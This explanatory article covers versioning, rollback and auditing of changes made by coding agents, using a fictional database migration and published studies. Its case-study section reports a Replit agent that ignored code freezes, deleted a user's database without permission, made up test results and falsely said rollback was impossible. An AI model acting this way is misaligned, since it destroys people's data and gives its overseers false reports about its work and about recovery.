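# Versioning, Rolling Back and Auditing AI-Written Changes in Production Systems

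## What production systems consist of and how changes to them are undone

A production system is the live version of a piece of software that real users depend on, such as a shop's website, a bank's payment service or a hospital's booking system. Engineers try out changes on separate development and testing copies before releasing them to production. They call a test copy that closely resembles the live system "staging". Versioning means keeping earlier states of a system so that people can compare them and return to one. Auditing means establishing afterwards who or what made a change, when, and with whose permission. Both practices are much older than modern AI and were developed for changes that people typed. Since 2025, a fast-growing share of changes has come from coding agents, which are AI models that carry out programming tasks on their own, editing files, running commands and calling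 outside services.

How hard a change is to undo depends mostly on what kind of thing changed. Suppose an online shop introduces gift cards. Programmers write the code for selling them, someone switches the feature on in the settings, the shop rents another server, the database gains a column for card balances, and customers receive emails and pay money. If the feature turns out to be broken a day later, the team can undo the code change in minutes but can't take back the emails.

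### Five layers of state

A system's state is everything that determines how it behaves now. It has four layers: source code, configuration, infrastructure and stored data. When undoing changes, it makes sense to add a fifth layer for the effects the system has already had on the outside world.

Source code is the text of a program. Engineers nearly always keep its history in Git, a version-control program described below, and can undo a change by telling Git to apply the opposite change.

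Configuration is the set of values that the program reads when it starts or runs, such as the database address, the secret keys for outside services, and the settings that turn features on. Teams keep much of it separate from the code because keys must stay secret and the test copy of the program needs different values from the live one. *Environments*, part of the manual of the large web-hosting company Vercel, describes a common arrangement. Each environment has its own variables, such as database connection details, and a changed value takes effect at the next deployment (when a version of the program is put onto the machines that run it). Past values may be recorded in a Git file, in the hosting provider's log, or nowhere. To undo a change, someone has to know the old value and put it back. In products built on AI models, the choice of model and the written instructions to it are also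 configuration.

Configuration gets less scrutiny than code but can do as much damage. In *The Rollback Is the Product*, the blogger paddo (2026) reviews published accounts of recent outages at Cloudflare, Amazon, Microsoft and GitHub. At Cloudflare, in November 2025, a change to database permissions made a query return duplicate rows, which produced a file too large for the program that had to read it and caused an outage of nearly six hours. At Microsoft, in October 2025, a valid customer setting triggered a latent bug and took a service down for eight and a half hours, even though Microsoft had a known-good snapshot of the configuration. According to paddo, every one of these outages also required a defect in the code, but the trigger was a kind of change that code review does not cover.

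Infrastructure means the machines, networks, storage disks and internet names on which the program runs. Most companies now rent these from a cloud provider and create or delete them with a command, which the provider can log. Many teams also use tools such as Terraform to describe the infrastructure they want in text files, which they keep in Git. Applying an older description recreates a deleted server or network, but not the data on the server's disk, because the description covers the disk and not its contents. Even a very small loss of infrastructure can cause a long outage. In October 2025, two copies of an ordinary (non-AI) automation program at Amazon fell out of sync, and one of them deleted a live entry in the system that translates internet names into addresses. paddo reports that the affected database service was down for nearly three hours and that the resulting failures lasted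 about fourteen hours.

Stored data includes customer records, orders, balances and uploaded files. Users write most of it throughout the day, so unlike the other layers, it has no natural pause at which to record a version. A conventional database overwrites old values with new ones. It keeps a log of recent writes, mainly to recover from crashes, and operators take copies at intervals. Undoing a change usually means restoring one of those copies. A few newer databases keep branches and history the way Git does, but most production data is not stored in them.

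A migration changes the structure of a database and often rewrites its data, which ties the code and data layers together. If the shop drops an old column from its orders table, the previous version of the program will no longer work because it still reads that column. As paddo points out, switching the new feature off does not help if the code that runs in its place needs something that has been removed. Teams usually guard against this by adding the new column first and keeping both until nobody expects to go back.

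Effects outside the system include sent emails, posted messages and completed payments. These cannot be reversed, and the records of them are largely held by others, in places such as a mail provider's log, a bank's ledger or a customer's inbox. paddo also includes mobile apps, because a company cannot remove an installed version from its users' phones, and cached web pages, because the temporary copies on other machines stay wrong for a while after someone corrects the original.

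### How Git stores versions

A Git repository is a folder of files together with its history, which is recorded as a series of commits. According to Git's documentation, a commit contains the full directory structure and the contents of every file in that version, the ID of the commit before it (its parent), the author and committer, each with a time, and a message. The ID is a cryptographic hash, a long number computed from the commit's contents, so changing even one character would produce a different ID. Git never changes a commit after creating it, and the command for "amending" a commit makes a new one with the same parent.

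Each version in Git includes every file, but Git stores each distinct file content only once. In a repository of 1,000 files, a commit that changes two of them adds two new file contents and points to the existing copies of the other 998. When programmers review a change, they look at the diff, a list of differences. Git computes the diff on request, instead of storing it, by comparing a commit with its parent. It can compare any two commits in the repository the same way.

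A branch is a name that points to one commit, the latest in a line of work. Git finds the branch's history by going from that commit to its parent, then to the parent's parent, and so on. Programmers start a branch to work without disturbing the main line and later merge it, which usually creates a commit with two or more parents. On sites such as GitHub, most merges go through a pull request, a proposal that colleagues can read and comment on before they accept it.

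Git keeps a history only of files that someone has added to it. Before committing, a programmer (or an agent) adds files to a list called the index, and the commit contains what the index holds at that moment. If an agent rewrites a file five times between two commits, Git has only the last version. Settings in a provider's control panel and rows in a database are not in Git unless someone exports them to a file and commits it.

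Git can also lose a commit that already exists. If someone moves a branch so that no name leads to an old commit, Git keeps the commit's ID in a log called the reflog and may delete the commit once the log entry has expired. Git doesn't copy the reflog to other machines, so a colleague's copy of the repository will not contain it.

### Ways of undoing a change

Engineers use several words for going back, often loosely. The table fixes a meaning for each, with the gift-card shop as the example.

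| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Revert | Record a new commit that applies the opposite of an earlier one and leaves later commits in place | An engineer reverts Tuesday's gift-card code; Wednesday's repair to the search page stays |
| Rollback | Put an earlier version of a program or system back into service | The team points the shop's web address at Monday's version |
| Restore | Replace current data with a saved copy, losing whatever came in since | At noon the team loads the 2 a.m. copy of the orders database and loses ten hours of orders |
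| Fix forward | Repair the failure with a further change | The card balance rounds wrongly, so the team releases a corrected formula |
| Compensating action | Offset an irreversible action with a new one | The shop refunds the customers whom it charged twice |

The Git manual describes a revert as recording new commits that reverse the effect of earlier ones, often a single faulty one. The earlier commits stay in the history. Git won't start a revert if the folder contains uncommitted changes, and the revert can stop partway if later commits changed the same lines. Newcomers can confuse `git revert` with two similarly named commands. `git restore` fetches individual files as they were in another commit, while `git reset --hard` discards all uncommitted changes, so someone who runs it by mistake instead of a revert loses work that Git never recorded.

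A rollback changes the running program but not the repository. It is quick when the hosting platform keeps finished versions. On Vercel, each deployment has its own address, and the last step of a production release is to point the public web address to the new deployment, so rolling back can be a matter of pointing it to an older one. Some companies automate rollbacks at scale. Stripe, a payments company, released its payment services 5,978 times in one year and automatically rolled back 1,100 of those releases for failing their checks, according to paddo, who adds that Stripe never said how many were false alarms. A rollback does not change the data, so if a migration has run since the older version was deployed, that version may not work with the current database.

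A restore is the only item in the table that routinely destroys good work, so operators hesitate to use it even when they have a sound copy. The older the copy, the more work they lose. Many databases can reduce the loss by replaying their log of writes on top of the copy, up to a chosen minute just before the damage.

The copy may be a snapshot or a backup. A snapshot is an image of the data at one moment. It is quick to make, often kept on the same system as the original, and very useful for recovering from a bad migration or a mistaken edit. A backup is meant to survive the loss of the original, so it has to be stored where the same accident or the same set of permissions cannot reach it, such as with another provider, in another account or in another building. A copy that can be deleted by the same command as the database is not a backup, even if the provider labels it as one.

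Migrations and effects outside the system may be impossible to reverse. For these, paddo recommends a tested way to fix forward, with the correcting transaction written before anyone needs it. For example, the shop should have working refund code on the day it starts selling gift cards.

### What a coding agent can reach

Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, is a fairly typical coding agent. A developer starts it in a folder and gives it a task. It then repeatedly gathers information, acts and checks the result, sometimes taking dozens of actions. To fix failing tests, for example, it might run the tests, read the errors, search for the relevant files, edit them and run the tests again. It also makes commits and opens pull requests when asked.

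Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* says the agent can read and edit files in its working folder, use any outside services the developer has connected, and run commands: "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too." Those commands can use the passwords, keys and tokens normally stored on a developer's machine, which give the agent access to the cloud provider's services. Vercel, for example, advertises more than 200 commands that let an agent operate its entire platform, and one short command is enough to deploy to the live site.

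Only the files are under version control by default, and only once someone commits them. Claude Code also saves a file's contents before editing it, and the developer can rewind to these saved versions, which Anthropic calls checkpoints. Anthropic states that checkpoints cover only file changes, not actions that affect databases, outside services or deployments. If the agent changes a file with a shell command instead of its editing tool, rewinding does not undo the change unless the agent had already edited that file with the tool in the same conversation.

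For everything else, Anthropic relies on permissions to stop bad actions before they happen. In manual mode, the agent asks before each file edit and shell command. Recent versions usually start in an automatic mode, in which a classifier (a program that sorts actions into risky and harmless) reviews most actions in the background and blocks the risky ones without asking anyone. André Balleyguier of Anthropic told a Vercel conference in London that companies should judge each action by how reversible it is and how much damage it could do, and contain the agent accordingly. This seems right, but it requires judging reversibility before the action runs, which is hard to do from the command line because the command that deletes a scratch database looks the same as the one that deletes the real database.

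### How many deployments agents now trigger

On June 17, 2026, Vercel announced that coding agents triggered more than half of all deployments to its platform, up from fewer than 3 percent six months earlier. Vercel said in a separate post that the share was still above 50 percent in September. The platform handles around six million deployments a day, according to a figure paddo reports from the company's June conference.

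The number includes previews, which are deployments to a private or temporary address where people can try a change while the live site stays as it was. Vercel creates one by default whenever somebody pushes a commit to a branch other than the production branch, or opens a pull request. An agent that pushes ten commits to a branch before a colleague merges it can account for ten previews and a single production deployment. Vercel's announcement did not separate previews from production deployments, so nobody outside the company can tell from it what share of changes to live sites comes from agents. Vercel also sells hosting for agents and has an interest in a high number. paddo reads the figure as a claim about who starts a change, and the figure supports little more than that.

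GitHub's data show a similar pattern at an earlier stage of the process. EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) reports that 110 million pull requests in September 2026 began with an agent's draft, more than 40 percent of the total, up from 17 percent in March. A pull request is only a proposal, and people reject many of them. At some companies, though, some proposals now reach production without a person approving them. Arthur Viegers of Cursor, which makes a rival coding agent, said at the London conference that Shopify and Amplitude already review and merge 60 to 70 percent of their low-risk pull requests automatically, while a two-line change to the login system still goes to a human.

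## A worked example: diffing and reverting one agent-written change

The following example is fictional, but each part of it is ordinary. An online shop keeps its customers' names in two database columns, `first_name` and `last_name`. A developer asks a coding agent to simplify customer names, because the two fields confuse people who have only one. The agent replaces the two columns with a single column, `full_name`, and edits 14 files so that the program uses it. It also moves the library that saves shopping baskets from version 4 to version 5, because the tests printed a warning about the old version. A colleague approves the pull request, and the change goes live at 10:00 with this migration, which rewrites 1.2 million rows:

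```sql
ALTER TABLE customers ADD COLUMN full_name text;
UPDATE customers SET full_name = first_name || ' ' || last_name;
ALTER TABLE customers DROP COLUMN first_name, DROP COLUMN last_name;
```

The first line adds the new column, the second fills it by joining the old names with a space, and the third deletes the old columns.

At 14:00 the job that prints parcel labels starts its daily run and fails, because it asks the database for `last_name`. The courier requires the surname in a field of its own. By then 4,000 new customers have signed up, and colleagues have made three more commits:

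- At 10:50, someone changed the greeting on the account page from "Hello" to "Welcome back", on a line that the agent had also edited.
- At 12:15, someone added a new file that sends birthday emails and addresses each customer by `full_name`.
- At 13:20, someone corrected the sorting of search results by price.

### What the diff shows and what it omits

The diff lists the lines removed and added in the 14 files. It includes the three lines of SQL, so an attentive reviewer could have seen that two columns would be removed. It does not include the 1.2 million pairs of old values, because the migration contains only the rule for processing them. The library update appears as a version number changing from 4 to 5. The library's own changes are in another repository. One of them makes version 5 compress each basket before saving it.

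The label job is missing from the diff too, because the agent did not edit it. Reviewers often have to supply this kind of knowledge themselves. In *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, Farrag (2026) matched the names in 92,042 review comments on agents' pull requests against the code in 2,034 GitHub repositories. In 6.5 percent of the comments, the reviewer named existing code outside the change. The matching misses many references, so the true share is probably higher.

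A text diff also doesn't record what kind of edit was made. Renaming something throughout a program is one action, but the diff shows it as dozens of unrelated line changes. *Beyond Text Editing* (2026) gives an example in which one programmer renames a function's parameter while another reorders the parameters. The two edits give the same result in either order when applied as operations, but they conflict as text patches because both rewrite the same line.

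### Three ways back

The obvious first attempt is `git revert`, which undoes the agent's commit with a three-way merge. Git compares the files as they stood just after that commit with both the current files and the files from just before the commit. Where only the current files differ, it keeps the later work. Where only the older files differ, it restores the old lines. Where both differ in the same area, it marks a conflict for a person to resolve.

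The greeting on the account page produces such a conflict. An engineer can resolve it in a minute by keeping "Welcome back" and putting `first_name` after it. The search correction causes no trouble. The birthday emails are a worse problem because Git reports no conflict. The agent never edited their file, so the revert leaves it unchanged. The file still uses `full_name`, which the reverted program no longer has, so the emails fail the next morning.

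If the agent's work arrived as a merge commit, the engineer must also tell Git which parent was the main line. According to Git's manual, reverting a merge declares that you will never want its changes. If the agent later repairs its branch and someone merges it again, Git brings in only the repair, not the original edits. To restore those edits, the team has to revert the revert commit.

Even a perfect revert leaves the database as it is, so the reverted program looks for two columns that no longer exist.

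Redeploying the 9:59 version of the program fails for the same reason. The old program reads `first_name` on nearly every page that a logged-in customer sees, so a fault in the parcel labels becomes an outage of most of the shop. It also can't read the baskets that customers have filled since 10:00, because the new library compressed them. Amazon's *Ensuring rollback safety during deployments* uses compression as an example of a "protocol change", a change in how programs write data for storage or for each other. Amazon found that such changes were the most common reason a deployment couldn't be rolled back. Even a tiny change can cause problems. If servers signal every five seconds that they are running and a new version signals every ten, servers still on the old version will treat the new ones as down and close the connection. A paper by Amazon's engineers on their database DynamoDB, in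 a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2022), adds that the state after a rollback may differ from the state before the deployment, and that teams often forget to test the rollback.

Restoring the 9:59 copy of the database brings the columns back. It also deletes the records of 4,000 customers and of every order since 10:00, though the payments for those orders went through.

A more careful team would load the copy beside the live database and restore only the two old columns, matching rows by customer number. Databases that keep a history of each row make this easier. Restoring the columns recovers the exact names of the 1.2 million earlier customers, except any who have edited their names since. It doesn't help with the 4,000 new customers, who typed their names into a single field.

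One of them is Mary Ann Lee. Her first name could be "Mary" and her surname "Ann Lee", or they could be "Mary Ann" and "Lee". Both pairs give the same text when joined with a space, so no program can recover the right pair from the text. Microsoft's *Advocating for Uptime* (2026), a guide to changing databases without downtime, splits names at the first space in its sample code, which would make her surname "Ann Lee". Microsoft warns that "real names are messy" and that a real migration would need to validate the rule, but validation can only find the doubtful names, not resolve them. The migration discarded the correct split for older customers, though the backup still has it. Nobody ever collected it for the new customers, so someone would have to ask them.

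The team would probably fix forward. It could change the label job to use the last word of `full_name` as the surname, accept that some labels will be wrong, and decide without time pressure whether to restore the old columns.

### When a team can undo one change and keep the next

The search correction survived the revert and the birthday emails did not, although neither shared a line with the agent's change. The theory that explains the difference comes partly from Darcs, a version-control system that stores changes where Git stores versions. Darcs' *Theory of patches* starts from two ideas, inverses and commuting. The inverse of a change is the simplest change that cancels it. To see what commuting means, write *A* for the agent's change, *B* for a later one, and *BA* for *A* followed by *B*. The two commute if someone can swap their order and get the same result:

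*BA* = *A′B′*

Here *A′* and *B′* are the same two changes, adjusted for their new positions, for example with shifted line numbers. To undo *A* alone, the team treats the history as *A′B′*, so that the agent's change comes last, and applies the inverse of *A′*. This leaves *B′*. If the swap fails, *B* depends on *A*, and the team has to undo or rewrite *B* first. The account-page greeting depends on the agent's change in this sense. To undo both changes, the team undoes *B* first and then *A*.

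In Pijul, a newer system built on the same ideas, two changes can either go in any order or one depends on the other. A user can remove an old change from the history without disturbing later ones that don't depend on it. Database researchers reached a similar result for operations on data. According to *Limits of Commutativity on Abstract Data Types* (2010), when operations commute, a program can undo one at any later time by applying its inverse. Suppose the shop wrongly gives a customer 50 loyalty points and later correctly gives her 20 more. It can subtract the 50 at any time. But if the program had *set* the balance each time, restoring the old balance would also erase the 20.

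The theory requires every change to have an inverse. Text patches always have one because they contain the lines they remove as well as the lines they add. The shop's migration doesn't record the names it removes, so it has no inverse.

The birthday emails show the other gap. As text, that commit and the agent's change commute perfectly, since they edit different files. As behaviour, they don't. *Automatic Detection and Resolution of Software Merge Conflicts* (2021) distinguishes three ways in which two branches can clash:

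- In a textual conflict, both branches edit the same line.
- In a compiling conflict, the texts combine but the compiler, which translates source code into a runnable program, rejects the result.
- In a dynamic conflict, the combined program crashes or does something unexpected when it runs.

Git looks only for textual conflicts, and it gets some of those wrong, as *MergirafSemi* (2026) illustrates. A line-based tool reports a false conflict when two developers add unrelated functions at the same place in a file, but merges without a warning when they add two functions with the same name and inputs at different places.

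Researchers call the underlying problem interference. *RefFilter* (2025) uses a definition in which two changes interfere if merging them breaks behaviour that either change established on its own, or behaviour that neither meant to change. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) gives an example. One programmer speeds up a shop by keeping recently used prices in a cache, and makes the existing update function clear a price from the cache whenever it changes. Another programmer, who hasn't seen this, adds a function that updates many prices directly in the database. Each change works alone, and Git merges them cleanly. But when a bulk update lowers a price from 100 to 80, the shop keeps charging the cached price of 100.

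So a team can undo the agent's change without undoing later ones only if the information it discarded still exists somewhere and every later change works without the agent's change. Neither condition is guaranteed just because the changes edit separate lines of text. Pijul's manual expresses confidence in the mathematics but still recommends testing and reviewing every change.

### The same change by expand and contract

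Engineers call the usual safeguard, keeping the old and new columns side by side for a while, the expand-and-contract method. Microsoft's guide describes it in six phases for a change in the opposite direction, from one name column to two. For the shop, the steps would be these:

| Step | What the team does | How it goes back |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Expand | Adds an empty `full_name` column and keeps the old two | Drops the empty column |
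| 2. Write both | Has the program fill all three columns; the sign-up form still asks for two names | Redeploys the previous version |
| 3. Backfill | Fills `full_name` for the 1.2 million older rows, 1,000 at a time | Leaves the new column unused |
| 4. Move reads | Switches pages and jobs to `full_name`, a few at a time | Switches them back |
| 5. Stop writing the old columns | Changes the sign-up form to ask for one name | Has to find a surname for everyone who has joined since |
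| 6. Contract | Drops the old columns | Also needs a backup |

The program has to start writing to the new column before anything reads from it. The backfill also has to finish first, because the column is empty in older rows until then. Running the backfill in small batches keeps it from locking the table while customers are using it.

The shop can easily reverse the change only until the end of step 4. Until then, every customer has a separate first name and surname, including those who signed up that morning. Microsoft describes dropping the column as the irreversible step, which is correct for its own example because a program can rebuild an outdated single name column by joining the other two. The shop is going from two columns to one, so it starts losing information a step earlier, when it stops asking for surnames on the form.

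If the team had worked this way, the label job would have run normally at 14:00, because `last_name` would still have been there and up to date. The team could have found the job during step 4 in the database's record of recent queries. Microsoft advises against the quicker test of blocking access to the old column to see what breaks, since that "turns discovery into an outage". A reader pointed out under Microsoft's guide that if the database requires a value in the old column, new sign-ups will fail in step 5 as soon as the program stops supplying one.

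Amazon handles changes of data format in a similar way, with two deployments. The first lets every server read the new format while still writing the old one. The second switches them to writing the new one. The team can roll back either deployment but not both, because the original program cannot read the new format. Amazon therefore waits between them, usually for a few days, and checks that every server has taken the first update. Engineers also rehearse the rollback in a test environment with several servers. They deploy to about half of them, then to all, and then roll everything back under simulated traffic. For the shop, this would have meant a first release that could read compressed baskets but didn't yet write them.

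This turns a morning's work into several releases over days or weeks, with some code that exists only for the transition. An agent can write that code quickly but can't shorten the wait between releases.

### Is any of this special to agents?

A person could have written the same migration and caused the same trouble. Years before coding agents existed, Leena S N (2019), in *Expand Contract Pattern for Continuous Delivery of Databases*, told a conference of system operators that changing a database's structure is "scary" and hard to roll back. The research on behavioural conflicts also began with human programmers. *Detecting Semantic Conflicts using Static Analysis* (2023) gives an example in which one developer makes a text-cleaning function turn "the_the_dog" into "the_dog", another edits different lines of the same function, and the merged version no longer does what the first developer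 intended. Agents also aren't clearly worse than people at knowing the rest of the codebase. When Farrag compared agents' and people's pull requests in the same repositories, reviewers referred to outside code more often as repositories grew, for both groups, and the evidence did not establish a robust difference between them.

I would expect agents to write unusually large changes, but the best comparison points the other way.

 

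Ogenrwot and Businge (2026), in *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code*, analysed 24,014 merged pull requests by five coding agents and 5,081 by people, all from open-source GitHub projects. They counted the lines added and deleted, files touched and commits in each pull request, then compared the two groups using Cliff's delta. If pull requests are paired at random, one from each group, Cliff's delta is the share of pairs in which one group has the higher number minus the share in which the other does. Zero means no difference between the groups, and 1 means no overlap.

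| Measure | Cliff's delta | Size of difference |
|---|---|---|
| Commits | 0.54 | Large |
| Files touched | 0.45 | Medium |
| Lines deleted | 0.45 | Medium |
| Lines added | 0.28 | Small |

Agents' pull requests typically changed fewer lines and touched fewer files than people's, though those from Claude Code and OpenAI Codex varied more than the other agents'. The shop's 14-file change would therefore be on the large side for an agent. The result for commits is harder to interpret. Ogenrwot and Businge write that people's pull requests often involve more commits, but their totals (440,295 commits for the agents and 23,242 for the people) work out at about 18 per pull request for agents and 4.6 for people. A few agent pull requests with very many commits could explain both statements, but Ogenrwot and Businge don't discuss the discrepancy.

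The study also checked whether the descriptions matched the code, using language models that score how close two texts are in meaning. Agents' descriptions scored slightly higher, averaging 0.94 against 0.93 on one model and 0.83 against 0.78 on another. A high score shows that a description is about the same subject as the code, but not that the code is correct or how often agents' changes later need fixing. The study covers only merged changes in a dataset from 2025, and the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

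Parallel work is a stronger candidate for a real difference, because one developer can run ten agents at once. Xu, Subramanian and Karthik (2026), in *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub*, examined 33,596 agent pull requests in 2,807 repositories and found that 79.4 percent were open at the same time as another agent pull request in the same repository. They then took one overlapping pair from each of 747 repositories and tried to merge the two. Of the 716 pairs they could test, textual conflicts occurred in 19.8 percent of those from the same agent product and 41.7 percent of those from different products, though only 0.5 percent of all overlapping pairs came from different products. About 42 percent of the conflicts involved whole files, for example because one agent had edited a file that the other had deleted. Ogenrwot and Businge had earlier built *AgenticFlict* (2026), a dataset of conflicts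 between agents' pull requests and the main codebase, and found conflicts in 27.67 percent of cases. Neither study gives a human rate for comparison, and both cover only textual conflicts.

For conflicts of behaviour, the evidence is mixed. Xia and colleagues had agents carry out 417 pairs of real tasks from the history of Django, a widely used web framework, without seeing each other's work. In 834 runs, combining the patches produced only one new failure. They then designed tasks to provoke such failures, in which a scripted change altered a Django function while an agent wrote code that used it. Of 108 runs, 105 failed after a clean merge. A short message describing the other change prevented failure in 82 percent of the runs. The researchers suspect that the real pairs caused so little trouble because developers and reviewers had already made the original changes compatible. If so, the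 low failure rate on those pairs is weak evidence about agents whose work nobody has reviewed yet.

The reasons for an agent's change are also easier to lose. At 14:00 the team wants to know why the basket library moved to version 5. A human author might remember, but the agent's reason, the warning in the tests, is in a chat session on one developer's laptop unless somebody copied it into the commit message. In a new session, the agent doesn't have that chat and can only guess the reason from the diff the team is already reading.

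The team also cannot recover the change by giving the agent the same instruction again. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on a standard set of 500 programming tasks, repeating each task ten times per setup. Runs of the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) and led to different solutions. One agent solved 52.9 percent of the tasks at least once in five attempts but only 15.5 percent in all five. Success rates still varied between runs when the temperature, which controls randomness, was set to zero, where the model should always choose the most likely next token.

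*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces most of that remaining variation to how busy the server is. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. A server processes requests in batches whose size depends on how busy it is, and batch size can change the order of the additions, which occasionally changes the chosen token. Thinking Machines shows that engineers can prevent this by writing the calculations so that batch size doesn't affect that order. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) is more optimistic, citing work in which regenerated text matched the original in more than 98 percent of tokens under fixed settings and reporting perfect repeatability for code-writing agents in its own test.

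These findings are compatible, because repeating one answer is much easier than repeating a long task. An agent reads files, test results and error messages as it works, and one different token early on can send it to a different file. By 14:00 the shop's repository has also changed, so even a perfectly repeatable model would start from different input. Git has kept the agent's code, so the team doesn't need to regenerate it. But if someone asks the agent to undo its morning's work, the result is a new change that needs at least as much review as the first.

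## Replit, July 2025: a deleted database and a false report about rollback

An agent can also be wrong about whether anyone can undo its work. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, an investor who runs SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was trying out Replit. Users of the platform describe an app in plain language, and an agent writes the code, sets up the database and puts the app online. The agent deleted the database of Lemkin's app and told him that nobody could restore it. Lemkin used Replit's rollback feature anyway, and it restored the data.

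### The order of events

Lemkin, who is not a programmer, started on July 10 and expected to need 30 days. He posted about the project on X almost daily, and *Replit's AI Agent Goes Rogue* (Rebholz, 2025) puts the posts in chronological order. The first days went well. In three and a half days, Lemkin ran up $607.70 in charges on top of a $25 monthly plan and wrote that he wasn't even mad, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025).

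On July 13 Lemkin noticed that the agent was adding invented people to the database and had overwritten data without asking. On July 16 the agent admitted that it had made up test results. Lemkin tried to stop the unwanted changes by declaring code freezes. During a code freeze nobody changes the program, and a software company can enforce this by blocking merges and deployments. Lemkin's freezes were only instructions in the chat, and nothing in the platform stopped the agent from violating them.

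Late on July 17 or early on July 18, during a code freeze, the database lost its contents. Lemkin asked the agent whether it had deleted everything without permission, and it said yes. LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025) reproduces parts of the exchange from Lemkin's screenshots. The agent wrote that it had run `npm run db:push` without asking, and that this had destroyed the records of 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* reports that the agent also wrote that it had "panicked" and rated the damage at 95 out of 100 when Lemkin asked for a score.

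The agent then told Lemkin that it had destroyed every earlier version of the database and that Replit's rollback did not cover databases. Both statements were false. Lemkin resumed work on the app after the rollback, declared another freeze on July 20, and reported that the agent violated the freeze within seconds.

### Which parts have support beyond Lemkin's posts

On July 20 Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed on X that an agent working in development had deleted data from the production database. He called this unacceptable, said that Replit had backups, and promised an investigation and a refund.

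Most of the detail comes from Lemkin alone. The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* notes that he did not post his exact prompts or the full sequence of events. It is also unclear how many times he warned the agent about the freeze. Lemkin said he had told it eleven times in capital letters "not to do this". The Register reports the remark alongside a complaint about a database of 4,000 fictional people, while SaaStr's account connects the eleven warnings with the freeze.

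The record counts have an even weaker source, the agent itself. In the same conversation, it was wrong about rollback and wrote that it had destroyed "months of work", though the project was about a week old. Its explanation of the cause is also incomplete. It said it panicked because database queries were coming back empty, and then ran `db:push`. If so, either the queries were faulty or the data was already gone. A command with that name normally changes a database's structure to match a description in the code, which can delete tables or columns but doesn't usually empty a table whose structure hasn't changed. The database's log would be better evidence than the agent's confession, which it gave in response to a leading question.

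Gil, in *Replit's AI Agent Wipes Company's Codebase During Vibecoding Session*, also places the first invented people on the fourth day, well before the deletion. The dates therefore don't support some retellings' claim that the agent invented people to hide the deletion. The agent admitted the deletion when Lemkin asked about it, and its only known false statements about the deletion concerned recovery.

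It is also debatable whether this was a production system. The Stack calls it a quickly made pet project. Fast Company, in a passage quoted by *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, describes it as a front end for a database of business contacts. SaaStr describes an app it was "working to build" for its community. The records apparently covered real people and companies, and Replit itself called the database production, but none of these accounts mentions a customer who lost service. The case is therefore good evidence of what an agent could reach on Replit in July 2025, but it offers little evidence of how much such an accident harms a working business.

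### Checking an agent's statement about recovery

Masad attributed the false statement to the agent's lack of access to Replit's internal documentation. Without it, the agent would have had to answer from general knowledge, and on many platforms, including Vercel, a rollback doesn't change the database. Nobody has shown that this caused the wrong answer, and it doesn't explain the agent's more specific claim that all the earlier versions were gone.

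Replit's public quick-start guide stated at the time that a rollback also reverts database changes. The Stack quotes the guide and blames Lemkin for not reading it, which is a little harsh, since Replit sells to people who don't write software and would naturally ask the agent. But anyone can check an agent's statement about recovery on the platform itself. Lemkin could find a version from before the deletion in the project's history and preview it without changing the current data. He later told Fortune that he would have challenged the agent if he had known what he had since learned.

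The check is urgent because platforms keep old versions only for a limited time. At the time, Replit's database history typically went back up to seven days. If Lemkin had believed the agent and started again from nothing, the last good version would have expired around July 25. It could be worse if an agent wrongly reports that a backup exists, because someone may then approve a permanent deletion, so it is safer to confirm the backup before deleting anything.

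On August 1, Replit announced that the agent could now consult Replit's documentation, and the company's *August 8, 2025* release notes added suggestions for when to roll back. This should make false answers rarer, but documentation doesn't guarantee correct ones. In a later forum thread, *The Replit Agent can't remember the database architecture*, a user complains that the agent kept saying development and production shared a database, even though the user had documented the separation in every way possible.

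### How a database can return to an earlier moment

The rollback worked because deleting the records did not erase the older version of the data. Replit and its database supplier at the time, Neon, both use copy-on-write storage, which never overwrites data that is still part of an older version.

The simplest form divides a disk into blocks and keeps a list of where the contents of each block are. To take a snapshot, the system copies the list and leaves the blocks where they are. Suppose it does this at 14:00 for a small contacts database, and at 14:05 somebody deletes all the contacts. The system writes the new, empty blocks in unused places and changes the live list to match:

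| Block | Contents at 14:00 | Address in the snapshot's list | Address in the live list after the deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | User accounts | A | A |
| 2 | Executives, first half | B | E (empty) |
| 3 | Executives, second half | C | F (empty) |
| 4 | Companies | D | G (empty) |

Both lists use the same copy of block 1. Rolling back replaces the live list with the snapshot's list, so the database reads from A, B, C and D again.

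Snapshots save more space on larger disks. A 10-gigabyte disk divided into one-megabyte blocks has 10,000 blocks. If each address takes 8 bytes, a snapshot copies 80 kilobytes instead of 10 gigabytes. After a change to three blocks, the two versions together take up 10,003 blocks, where two full copies would take 20,000. However, the system can't reuse an old block while any list still contains its address, so a database with heavy traffic and a long history can occupy far more space than its current contents. Because the versions share their unchanged blocks, losing one of those blocks damages all of them, so they are snapshots and not backups by the definitions used earlier.

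The arrangement also makes the agent's claim to have destroyed all versions implausible. An ordinary database command changes only the current version. The underlying storage system keeps the old blocks until their retention period ends or someone with permission to manage the storage deletes them.

Replit's December 2025 article *Inside Replit's Snapshot Engine*, by Brewster and Chávez, describes how the company does this for a project's files. Since 2023 Replit has kept them on virtual disks whose blocks are in Google's cloud storage, so it can copy a whole project almost instantly. The article also covers databases that Replit can copy in the same way, and the company's plans to let several agents try different solutions in parallel on separate copies.

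In July 2025 the databases ran on Neon, a hosted version of the Postgres database. Neon stores a record of each change, called a delta. To show a page of data as it was at 14:00, it can take an older version of the page and apply the changes made up to 14:00. A branch starts from one such moment and adds its own later changes without affecting the original. Landgraf and Soto (2025), in *Build Checkpoints For Your Agent Using Neon Snapshots*, explain that a restore switches the live branch to the saved state, so the database doesn't have to load a full copy.

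### How a checkpoint joins code and data

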